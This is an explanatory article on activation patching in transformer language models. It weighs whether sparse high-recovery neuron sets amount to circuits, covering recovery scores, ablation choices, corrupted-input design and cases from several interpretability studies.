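# Do a few high-recovery neurons make a circuit? Activation patching and sparse results in small transformers

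## The patching experiment and the inference drawn from it

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research concerned with explaining a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher runs a model on one input, copies some of its internal values into a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Researchers use it mainly for localisation, which means finding the parts of a model that a given behaviour depends on.

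Those parts can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron. At the level of neurons, the results are often very sparse. In a model with tens of thousands of neurons, a dozen may be enough to restore most of a behaviour when patched, or to preserve most of it when the experimenter switches the others off. Researchers disagree about when it is safe to draw the natural conclusion that these neurons are the circuit for that behaviour, meaning the mechanism that produces it. Their disagreement centres on details of the experiment.

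### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then modifies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that much later work on circuits builds on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream works as a channel between layers. In small models, the vector at each position contains a few hundred numbers.

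A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, which is how a name at the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The block multiplies the stream vector r by a matrix, passes every entry of the result through a nonlinear function f, and projects back down. Leaving out biases and normalisation:

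h = f(W r)

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

A neuron is one entry of h. Its activation hᵢ is a number that varies with the input, and the neuron adds hᵢ times a fixed vector vᵢ to the stream. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models compute h by multiplying two projections together, but the same definition applies. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines a neuron as one coordinate of whatever enters the block's final projection.

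The exact place patched affects how sparse the result is. Because f acts on each entry of h separately, those entries are arguably natural units, whereas one could rotate the residual stream, and the matrices around it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than most in this literature. They found that circuits made of entries of h, the input to the final projection, were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP output. Some of the sparsity in a "few neurons" result therefore comes from the choice of what to count.

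After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

### Three runs and a score

Arora and colleagues used a standard grammar test that serves as an example here. The verb should be plural ("are") after "The parents" and singular ("is") after "The parent". If the behaviour to explain is the plural verb, "The parents" is the clean input, which produces the behaviour, and "The parent" is the corrupted input, which does not. The two inputs differ only in the number of the noun. Patching also needs inputs of equal length in tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

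*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The parents" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The parent" and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, the model processes "The parent" again, but the researcher overwrites the chosen neurons' activations with the saved ones. The rest of the computation then runs as usual on the altered stream.

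Suppose a neuron has activation 0.2 on "The parent" and 1.7 on "The parents". Patching the second value into the first run adds 1.5 times the neuron's vector vᵢ to the residual stream at that position, and later heads and neurons respond to the difference. Patching a neuron that has the same activation in both runs adds nothing, regardless of its role in the computation.

Papers count the neurons in a circuit differently, so two circuits of twelve neurons may not be comparable in size. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Yavuz intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, so "12 neurons" there means twelve activations at one position.

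To measure the result, most researchers use the logit difference m, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives because it cancels out any component that raises both candidates equally, such as one that signals only that a verb comes next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so that a component's addition to the stream corresponds to an addition to the score. Recovery puts this on a common scale. For a set S of patched neurons,

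R(S) = (m(patched with S) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one, and patching S raises the corrupted run's score to 2.5. The patch has closed 4.5 points of the 6-point gap, so R(S) = 0.75. R is 0 when the patch has no effect on the score and 1 when it fully restores the clean score. R can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, because a patch can push the score below its corrupted value or past its clean one. When the clean and corrupted scores are close together, the denominator is small, so even a trivial change in the score can produce a very large R.

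Recovering three quarters of the gap also doesn't mean finding three quarters of the mechanism. In the same example, a patch that only removed the model's preference for "is" would bring m to 0 and give a recovery of one third, even though the model still wouldn't prefer "are". For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. The recoveries of individual neurons don't have to add up either. Yavuz measured every subset of twelve-neuron groups in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and found that, on average, a subset had a smaller effect than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

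A perfect recovery score can even follow from the layout of the network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports one from Mamba-130M, a small language model that is not a transformer but allows the same experiment. The paper used the recovery formula with the logit of the correct label in place of a logit difference. Patching the output of the final block at the position where the model gives its answer produced a recovery of exactly 1.000. This result was guaranteed because only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that block, and the patch gives them the same input as in the clean run. The score could therefore serve only as a check that the code worked, and the experimenters treated it as one.

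### Denoising, noising and ablation

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, a method called denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the model needs them to maintain it.

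Noising is one of a family of interventions called ablations, which remove a component's contribution. But the rest of the network still needs a number as input where the neuron's activation was. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component, so every ablation has to substitute some value. Three replacement values are in common use.

- Zero ablation writes in 0.
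- Mean ablation writes in the neuron's average activation over some dataset.
- Resampling ablation writes in the activation that the neuron takes on another input. When that input is the corrupted prompt, this is noising.

If a neuron has an activation of 2.6 on the prompt under study and averages 2.5 elsewhere, zero ablation changes the activation by 2.6 and mean ablation by 0.1. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on an activation's average roughly as a fixed offset. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes only what varies across the dataset, so the result depends on the choice of dataset. In their task the model reads, for example, that Mary and John visited a shop and that "John gave a drink to", and has to supply the next word, "Mary". They took their averages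 over similar sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice.

Ablation also supplies two standard scores for a candidate set of components C. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's score remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside C. Completeness measures how much remains when the experimenter ablates C itself. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, with every m averaged over a dataset,

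faithfulness(C) = (m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing intact))

completeness(C) = (m(all but C intact) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing intact))

"Nothing intact" means the experimenter has ablated every component under study. An ideal set has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" is unfortunate, since a lower score means a more complete set.

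In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. They built it so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". The team found 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Each score is the probability of "eat" under zero ablation divided by its original probability. The probability stays at about 0.93 when every other neuron is set to zero, and falls to about 0.2 when only the 11 are. The 11 neurons therefore account for most of the prediction on this prompt, but the remaining fifth must come from elsewhere in the network.

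These scores are hard to compare across papers because the methods differ. Arora and colleagues use logit differences, mean ablation and a subtracted baseline, while Korznikov and colleagues use none of these. Wang and colleagues, who introduced both criteria in their study of GPT-2 small, measured faithfulness as the gap between two logit differences. The full model scored 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads scored 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's performance. Their completeness test was much stricter than the later formula. It required the circuit without K and the full model without K to behave alike for *every* subset K of the circuit. The completeness score above corresponds only to the case where K is the whole circuit.

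Recovery and faithfulness test neurons under different conditions, though people sometimes treat them as two versions of one measurement. In a denoising run, the chosen neurons receive their activations from a clean run, in which every earlier part of the model was working. In a faithfulness run, they have to compute their activations from whatever the upstream ablations have left. Neurons can therefore do well on recovery and badly on faithfulness if they depend on neurons outside the list to produce the right activations.

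### From a high score to "the circuit"

In this literature, "circuit" can loosely mean a small set of components that preserves a behaviour under a stated intervention, or strictly mean a set of connected components whose joint computation explains the behaviour.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explicitly adopt a definition close to the loose one, and add that it depends on the method of discovery. Wang and colleagues were looking for something closer to the strict sense, a part of the model that is both responsible for the task and understandable to a person. Problems arise when researchers use evidence for a circuit in the loose sense to support a conclusion about one in the strict sense. Often they don't state this step but imply it by using the definite article, as in "the indirect-object circuit", a habit that Makou and colleagues also criticise.

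A recent demonstration shows how easily this can happen. Yavuz describes an experiment by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on Qwen3-32B, a model far larger than the ones at issue here. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model answers "Scar". When the experimenters removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. This is a real causal effect with a sensible control, and Yavuz says that Goodfire's wider claims do not rest on it. But the public account does not report how the experimenters settled on 18, what they wrote into the neurons to remove them, or how smaller parts of the group behave. A reader who concludes that the 18 neurons are the model's *Lion King* circuit has made assumptions about these missing details without noticing.

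Written out in full, for a patching experiment on k neurons, the inference runs like this:

1. Patching k neurons gives high recovery.
2. The result does not hang on this particular corrupted input.
3. It does not hang on the replacement values.
4. The set is smaller than scoring and searching alone would produce.
5. The model relies on these neurons in its ordinary runs.
6. The neurons are connected in a computation that explains the output.

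Therefore, these neurons are the circuit.

Premise 1 is almost enough by itself to establish a "circuit" in the loose sense, since it more or less restates the definition. The strict sense requires all six premises, and a recovery score supports only the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern of interventions in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

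Even premise 1 is vague, because "high" recovery has no agreed threshold and recovery trades off against k. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging recovery and k together, and would be more impressed by recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

The other five premises concern things that the recovery formula leaves out. R(S) is measured on one clean input and one corrupted input, or averaged over pairs built in the same way. With "The parents" and "The parent", a neuron that signals that a verb comes next will behave the same way in both runs and score zero, although without it the model might not produce a verb. A different corrupted input could put that neuron at the top of the list. The formula also uses only one replacement value, the clean activation, so it doesn't show what another value would do. This matters most when the supporting evidence comes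 from ablations. *Through the Looking Glass* kept a circuit intact and replaced everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, and in 3% when it was resampled from other inputs.

An account of how the set S was chosen is also missing. Yavuz ranked all the neurons in the relevant layers by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, measured the most promising ones directly, and kept twelve. This is ordinary practice, but any ranking of thousands of neurons has a top twelve, and those twelve will usually have a larger effect than twelve drawn at random. Such a search is designed to return a short list, whether or not the mechanism behind the behaviour involves only a few neurons.

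Premise 5 is about how the model works without intervention. In a patched run, a few neurons have the activations they would have for "The parents" while the rest of the network processes "The parent", and possibly no natural input would ever produce that combination. Patching restores the behaviour in this mixed state, but that doesn't show that the model depends on those neurons in clean runs. It may not, if other neurons can do the same job.

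The formula ignores connections between the neurons in S, so it would give the same number whether they feed into one another or each act on the output separately. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate what patching can miss with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted inputs are random words, patching that neuron restores the answer completely, while patching the head alone restores nothing because "Peace" is still absent. The experiment therefore finds only the neuron, with a perfect score, although the mechanism also includes the head, both words and the paths between them.

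## Results in which a few neurons carry a behaviour

The first premise, that patching a small set of neurons gives high recovery, is the least controversial of the six. Since 2020, several groups have found such sets in different models and with different methods. Some of the sets still give high recovery on inputs that weren't used to find them, so the results are hard to attribute to noise.

### Gender bias and the word "an"

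In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics, to language models. The method divides the effect of a change in the input into a part that travels through a chosen intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. Suppose a model prefers "she" after "The nurse said that" and "he" after "The man said that". To measure the part that travels through one neuron, a researcher uses activation patching on that neuron alone, running the model on the nurse sentence but giving the neuron the activation it has on the man sentence. Any shift towards "he" came through that neuron.

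Vig and colleagues measured the effects of individual neurons and attention heads on gender bias, using three datasets, and found that these effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Some components increased the bias and others reduced it, so a small set of influential neurons can include neurons with opposing effects.

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) reports a single-neuron result that came out of a 48-hour hackathon. Miller and Neo asked how GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, predicts "a" or "an" before it has produced the word that follows. They first tried GPT-2 small, but gave up looking for a prompt that made "an" its top prediction. Their clean prompt has a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large then gives "an" a probability of 64%. In the corrupted prompt, "lemon"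 replaces "apple", and the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an".

Patching the whole MLP block of layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference between "an" and "a", while patching only neuron 892 of that block recovered 50%. The net contribution of the block's other 5,119 neurons was therefore slightly negative on this pair of prompts.

In addition to measuring recovery, Miller and Neo compared the neuron's output vector (vᵢ in the earlier notation) with the vectors the model uses to score each token, and found that it matched "an" far better than almost any other token. The neuron therefore raises the logit of "an" more or less directly. They also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The trend was noisy, which they took as a hint that other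 parts of the model can also produce "an".

Readers of the post questioned the choice of task. One suspected that "a" versus "an" might have been selected after a search over many similar small tasks. The authors replied that it was the first task they had looked at, and that they continued because a single-neuron mechanism was exciting. They also agreed that one pair of prompts can show a neuron's importance only for that pair. Selection may still affect the literature as a whole, since a hackathon team that found a diffuse mechanism would probably have had less to write up.

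Another reader asked about the part of the effect that the neuron didn't account for. Some of the apparent shortfall came from comparing two graphs with different scales, but not all of it. When the authors converted the residual stream to logits after each layer, the switch to "an" seemed to happen almost entirely at layer 31's MLP, yet patching that block recovered only half of the gap. They weren't sure why, but guessed that a later MLP block, still running on "lemon", pushes the prediction back towards "a". They had also looked for what drives neuron 892, and no single earlier layer stood out. So they could explain what the neuron does to the output, but not how the model computes its activation from "apple".

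### About two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Much of the later work starts from the agreement experiments that Arora and colleagues ran in Llama 3.1 8B. Before these, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit for circuits because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it activates on several unrelated concepts. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Arora and colleagues tested neurons and learned features in the same way.

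The test has four sentence templates. The simplest is "The parents", and the harder ones put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each template the team used 300 pairs of inputs to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to evaluate the result.

The team estimated the effect of patching each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two inputs of a pair by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. They ranked the neurons using this estimate, then measured the faithfulness and completeness of the top k under mean ablation. They left the attention heads intact and did not include them in the count.

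The method of computing the gradient affected the results. Integrated gradients, a standard method, averages the gradient over several points between the two activation values. Relevance patching (RelP), a newer method, computes it once, on a version of the model in which every nonlinear operation has been frozen into a linear one. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons, or roughly one in 2,300, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs.

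The held-out pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs, so testing on them can detect a set of neurons that works only for particular nouns, but not one that works only for particular sentence structures. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons without corrupted inputs, using zero as the comparison value, and circuits of neurons were again much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

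The hundredfold difference between those two units arises largely because a single MLP neuron can change every entry of the block's output. Suppose the residual stream has only four entries and a neuron's output vector is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1). If that neuron's activation rises by 1.5, the four entries of the block's output change by 0.75, −0.45, 1.2 and 0.15. An experimenter who can keep or ablate only output entries has to keep all four to preserve that neuron's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 entries per position, so one neuron's contribution can be spread over thousands of them.

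A researcher who may choose any direction in activation space can often find one that carries most of a behaviour, so complete freedom to choose units would make sparsity trivial. This objection applies less to neurons, because researchers can't adjust them to suit the task.

When a neuron counts as a separate node at each token position, the number of nodes can exceed the number of neurons. For example, 200 nodes would be only 100 distinct neurons if each one mattered at two positions.

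The same team traced a behaviour with more steps in the instruction-tuned version of the model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model must first get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

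These are strong causal results, but they look less sparse once the connections between neurons are counted. For the agreement task, Arora and colleagues looked for the links among the top 1,000 neurons that had to be kept, and needed about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

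### Agreement neurons during training

If a small set of neurons were an accident of one experiment, we would have little reason to expect the same neurons at a different stage of training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement neurons at many checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the Pythia models. They studied one training run of a model with a billion parameters and ten runs of a model with 410 million, using different random seeds. Their sentences put a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet", which needs "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are".

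Their sufficiency score for a set of neurons amounts to the recovery score R. They measured a set's necessity by how much mean-ablating it removes the model's preference for the correct verb. Their measure k₅₀ is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons, all at the subject noun, that scores at least 50% on both. The k₅₀ values are estimates, because the team tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

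The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. After that their accuracy changed little, but k₅₀ generally fell until about halfway through training. In the billion-parameter model it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 neurons were among the earlier 42. Twenty of them were in the set at step 50,000, and 18 were in the set at the end of training, step 143,000. In the smaller model, the neurons common to every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of each run's smallest set. In two of the ten runs, k₅₀ rose sharply late in training, and both rises coincided with sudden jumps in the training loss.

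This stability is good evidence that the ranking reflects something real in the model. The figure of about 20 isn't comparable to Arora and colleagues' 200, though, because it is for half of the effect at a single token position, while theirs is for nearly the whole effect across all positions.

Yao and colleagues also built a circuit by hand for the final billion-parameter model. It has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the noun's number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there that act on the choice of verb. These 18 neurons are unrelated to the 18 *Lion King* neurons. The circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The layers and positions it was drawn from contain about 6,000 times as many neurons, and intervening on all of them, together with the head, raised these figures only to 83% and 88%.

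The circuit also worked outside the template used to find it. It was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. The paper describes the circuit as incomplete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and the circuit leaves out the first MLP block because ablating that block damaged the model in general.

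Early in training, a different head had carried most of the number information. As the new head took over, neurons that had fed the old one began to feed the new one instead. The set of neurons stayed largely the same even though the path from subject to verb had changed, so finding a stable set of neurons isn't enough to establish how they are connected.

### Searching without a chosen task

The experiments so far began with a behaviour that a person had picked. The worry about Miller and Neo's choice of task applies less to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, in which Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the prediction. They then grouped neurons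 that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and called the groups communities.

A community had to pass three tests on new prompts. The team used KL divergence to measure how far each intervention moved the model's next-token probabilities, with 0 meaning no change. First, setting the community's neurons to zero had to change the prediction substantially (at least 0.7). Second, zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to change it little (at most 0.2). Third, zeroing the MLP neurons in those layers, including the community, had to change it substantially, since otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass. In the last two tests, the team did not zero a handful of neurons that rank highly on a large share of all prompts.

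After the article "an", one community of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping these six and four of the always-important neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in their layers, gave a median of 0.053.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. The figure was 3.3% when a single community had to account for at least twelve layers. The rest of the network ran normally in every case, so these communities explain only what certain layers contribute to a prediction.

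Shilov and colleagues consider it possible that the other nine tenths of prompts involve computations that a few neurons can't carry, or that the search missed the neurons that do. The communities they found tend to do simple jobs. A language model labelled a large sample of them, classifying 42% as completing common phrases such as "make up" and about 20% as suppressing a particular word. Retrieval and computation accounted for under 4%. Such labels can be wrong, but they suggest that a researcher who picks a narrow, frequent behaviour is looking where sparse sets are most likely to exist.

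### Whether neurons are clean units

Goodfire, where most of that team works, had made a more general case in Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which includes the *Lion King* example. According to Shilov and colleagues, the essay proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising, step by step, across related patterns. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to one extended family of related patterns, and researchers should study neurons directly.

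The evidence that a few neurons carry a behaviour is mixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are learned substitutes for an MLP block, built from features that are rarely active. Although nothing forces those features to line up with neurons, around half of the feature activity in the later layers came from features whose input and output directions both closely matched a single neuron. These features recurred more consistently than the others across transcoders trained from different random seeds.

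Shabalin and Piotrowski also found limits to this. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their whole range of activation they were polysemantic. Matches were also much rarer in early layers. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase in about three quarters of cases, while neurons almost never did. A neuron can therefore matter a great deal for agreement on a set of test sentences and still have other functions in other text, which is a reason to be careful about calling it an "agreement neuron".

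### Addition: one per cent of the neurons is still thousands

Papers often report sparsity as a percentage, but a small percentage can still be a large number of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adds two whole numbers below 100. They ranked its neurons by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient, and set all but the top 1% to their mean activations. The model still completed 80% of the prompts.

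One per cent of GPT-J's MLP neurons is 4,587 neurons, too many for anyone to work out a mechanism by inspecting them one at a time. GPT-J has exactly as many MLP neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, so the addition set can be compared directly with the agreement set from Arora and colleagues, and it is more than twenty times as large.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a fairly compact account of what the neurons do. They found that the model represents a number by its position on a straight line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model adds by combining the positions for a and b into the position for a + b, much like turning the hand of a clock. If this is right, the input to each neuron should rise and fall with a, b and a + b at those same periods. The researchers fitted a formula with this pattern to every neuron in the set, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance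 of the real ones. They could not isolate the step that combines the two positions. Still, their explanation is short because thousands of neurons follow one pattern, so the number of neurons would have been a poor guide to its simplicity.

Addition can also look much sparser than this. Shilov and colleagues report a community of eight neurons, in two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that is necessary and sufficient on a range of addition prompts. However, both the model and the test were different. The test of the eight neurons left the other thirty layers running, while the test of the 4,587 fixed every other neuron in the model at its mean. A neuron count means little unless the researcher also states what was left running, because a smaller intervention leaves more of the computation to parts of the model that were not counted.

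### Selected neurons against random ones

These researchers found large differences when they compared their neurons with random ones. Ablating six random neurons instead of the "an" community left most predictions almost unchanged. The divergences were concentrated near zero, compared with a median of 4.99 for the six neurons in the community. Goodfire's 18 neurons also clearly outperformed 18 random ones from the same layers.

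Random neurons are a weak baseline, because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt. Shilov and colleagues also tried a harder one, shuffling neurons within each layer among communities that had passed the tests. The shuffled groups had the same sizes and layers as the real communities and contained only neurons from working groups. They accounted for 2.9% of held-out prompts, and the real communities for 9.9%. Communities built from the most active neurons, with no estimate of causal effect, did no better than the shuffled ones, at 2.5% to 2.7%. It clearly matters which neurons are grouped together, and high activation alone is a poor way to find them. But the shuffled groups' 2.9% also shows that a group with no common function can sometimes pass tests of necessity and sufficiency, particularly when the experimenters try each group on many combinations of layers, as they did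 here.

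## How the corrupted input decides which neurons can score

Premise 2 is that the result does not depend on one particular corrupted input. This is not guaranteed, because the experimenter writes that input, and the choice determines which neurons can score at all.

### No change, no score

If a neuron has the same activation on both inputs, patching it changes nothing and its recovery is 0, even if the model needs it to produce the behaviour. Noising also misses the neuron, because it swaps the same two equal activations in the other direction.

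Attribution patching has the same limitation because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. When that difference is zero, the score is zero regardless of the gradient. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns users about a related mistake, which is supplying a corrupted input that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as a paraphrase. Such a pair gives attribution patching no signal for ranking components.

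A neuron with the same activation in both runs is guaranteed to score exactly zero only when it is patched alone. In a group, patching neurons in earlier layers can change a later neuron's activation from the value it had in both runs. Adding that later neuron to the group fixes it at that value, which can change the group's score. But a search that begins by ranking neurons one at a time will already have discarded it.

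Yavuz found twelve such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Their values barely vary from one capital-city question to the next. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while giving them their values from other questions changed almost nothing.

Researchers usually choose a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one way, like "The parents" and "The parent". Suppose 1,000 neurons help a model produce a verb after a noun, and 30 of them respond to whether the noun is plural. With this pair, only those 30 can score. The subtraction removes the other 970 before the ranking begins, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they are unimportant. The list is short partly because the two inputs are so similar.

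### An illustration with two neurons

The following model is invented. Neuron g signals that the task applies (for agreement, that a verb comes next), and neuron s signals which answer is right, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The score is their product:

m = g × s

On the clean input, g = 1 and s = 1, so m = 1. Both neurons are necessary, since setting either one to zero brings the score to zero. The table gives the recovery from denoising under three corrupted inputs.

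| Corrupted input | g | s | Corrupted score | Patch g | Patch s | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Task cue removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the corruption flips the answer, patching s recovers everything and patching g recovers nothing. When it removes only the task cue, the result is the reverse. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would report a perfect one-neuron result, and the corrupted input would determine which neuron it was. When the corruption removes both signals, patching either neuron alone recovers nothing, because the other factor is still zero. A researcher who patched one neuron at a time would then find no neurons, and might conclude that the behaviour is spread thinly over the network when it depends on two neurons.

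Heimersheim and Nanda describe this last case as an AND gate and recommend noising for it. In the clean run, setting either g or s to its corrupted value of 0 destroys the score, so noising finds both. But if the corruption only flips the answer, noising can't find g, because g is 1 in both runs. Reversing the direction of the patch therefore finds neurons that work only together, but not neurons that have the same value in both runs.

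Partial corruption can be even more misleading. Suppose the corrupted input flips the answer and also weakens the task cue, so that g = 0.5 and s = −1. The corrupted score is −0.5. Restoring g to 1 lowers the score to −1, a change of −0.5. The gap between the corrupted and clean scores is 1.5, so the recovery is −1/3. A neuron that is necessary for the behaviour appears to work against it, because restoring the neuron strengthens the wrong answer.

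A division like the one between g and s occurs in real models. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies how Gemma-2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, learns a task from examples in its prompt. In one task, the examples pair words with their capitalised forms, so they carry information about both the rule that links the two words and the kind of word to produce. When the experimenters disturbed the rule but left the kind of output intact, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words. When they disturbed the kind of output, the model produced other tokens.

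### Choosing which words differ

The same sentence can supply several minimal pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean input. Using an Italian version as the corrupted input would locate the parts of the model that register the language, while replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre would locate the parts that deal with the landmark. A researcher could compare "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find where the model determines which fact to recall about the landmark.

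They also list corruptions for the indirect-object task. The names in the clean prompt run "Mary and John … John", and the answer is "Mary". Adapted to that prompt, their main cases are these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
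| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether any name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All of these together |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such a choice affects the result in GPT-2 small. They patched each attention head separately, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads in their circuit into classes. Three name movers copy a name into the prediction, and two negative name movers work against that prediction. Four S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name.

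In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the effect of patching by logit difference. This detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. In another experiment, with the same model and clean prompts, they left the second "John" alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. Patching then detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads or any other heads.

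The disappearance fits what the heads do. Replacing the first two names with random ones removes "Mary" from the corrupted prompt. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then steers the name movers correctly, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. A name mover's clean output contains the name, so patching it raises the correct logit directly. This resembles the two-neuron illustration because the steering signal and the name are useful only together.

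Zhang and Nanda advise corrupting different tokens in turn whenever a prompt has more than one that matters. The wording around those tokens can matter too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports very little overlap between the circuits found with different sentence templates for the same task.

 The models in that 2026 study were GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the tasks included subject-verb agreement.

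### Noise or another word

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of its important tokens, so they don't need to write a second prompt. Meng and colleagues used this method to study factual recall in 2022. Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement, in which the experimenter swaps the important tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum".

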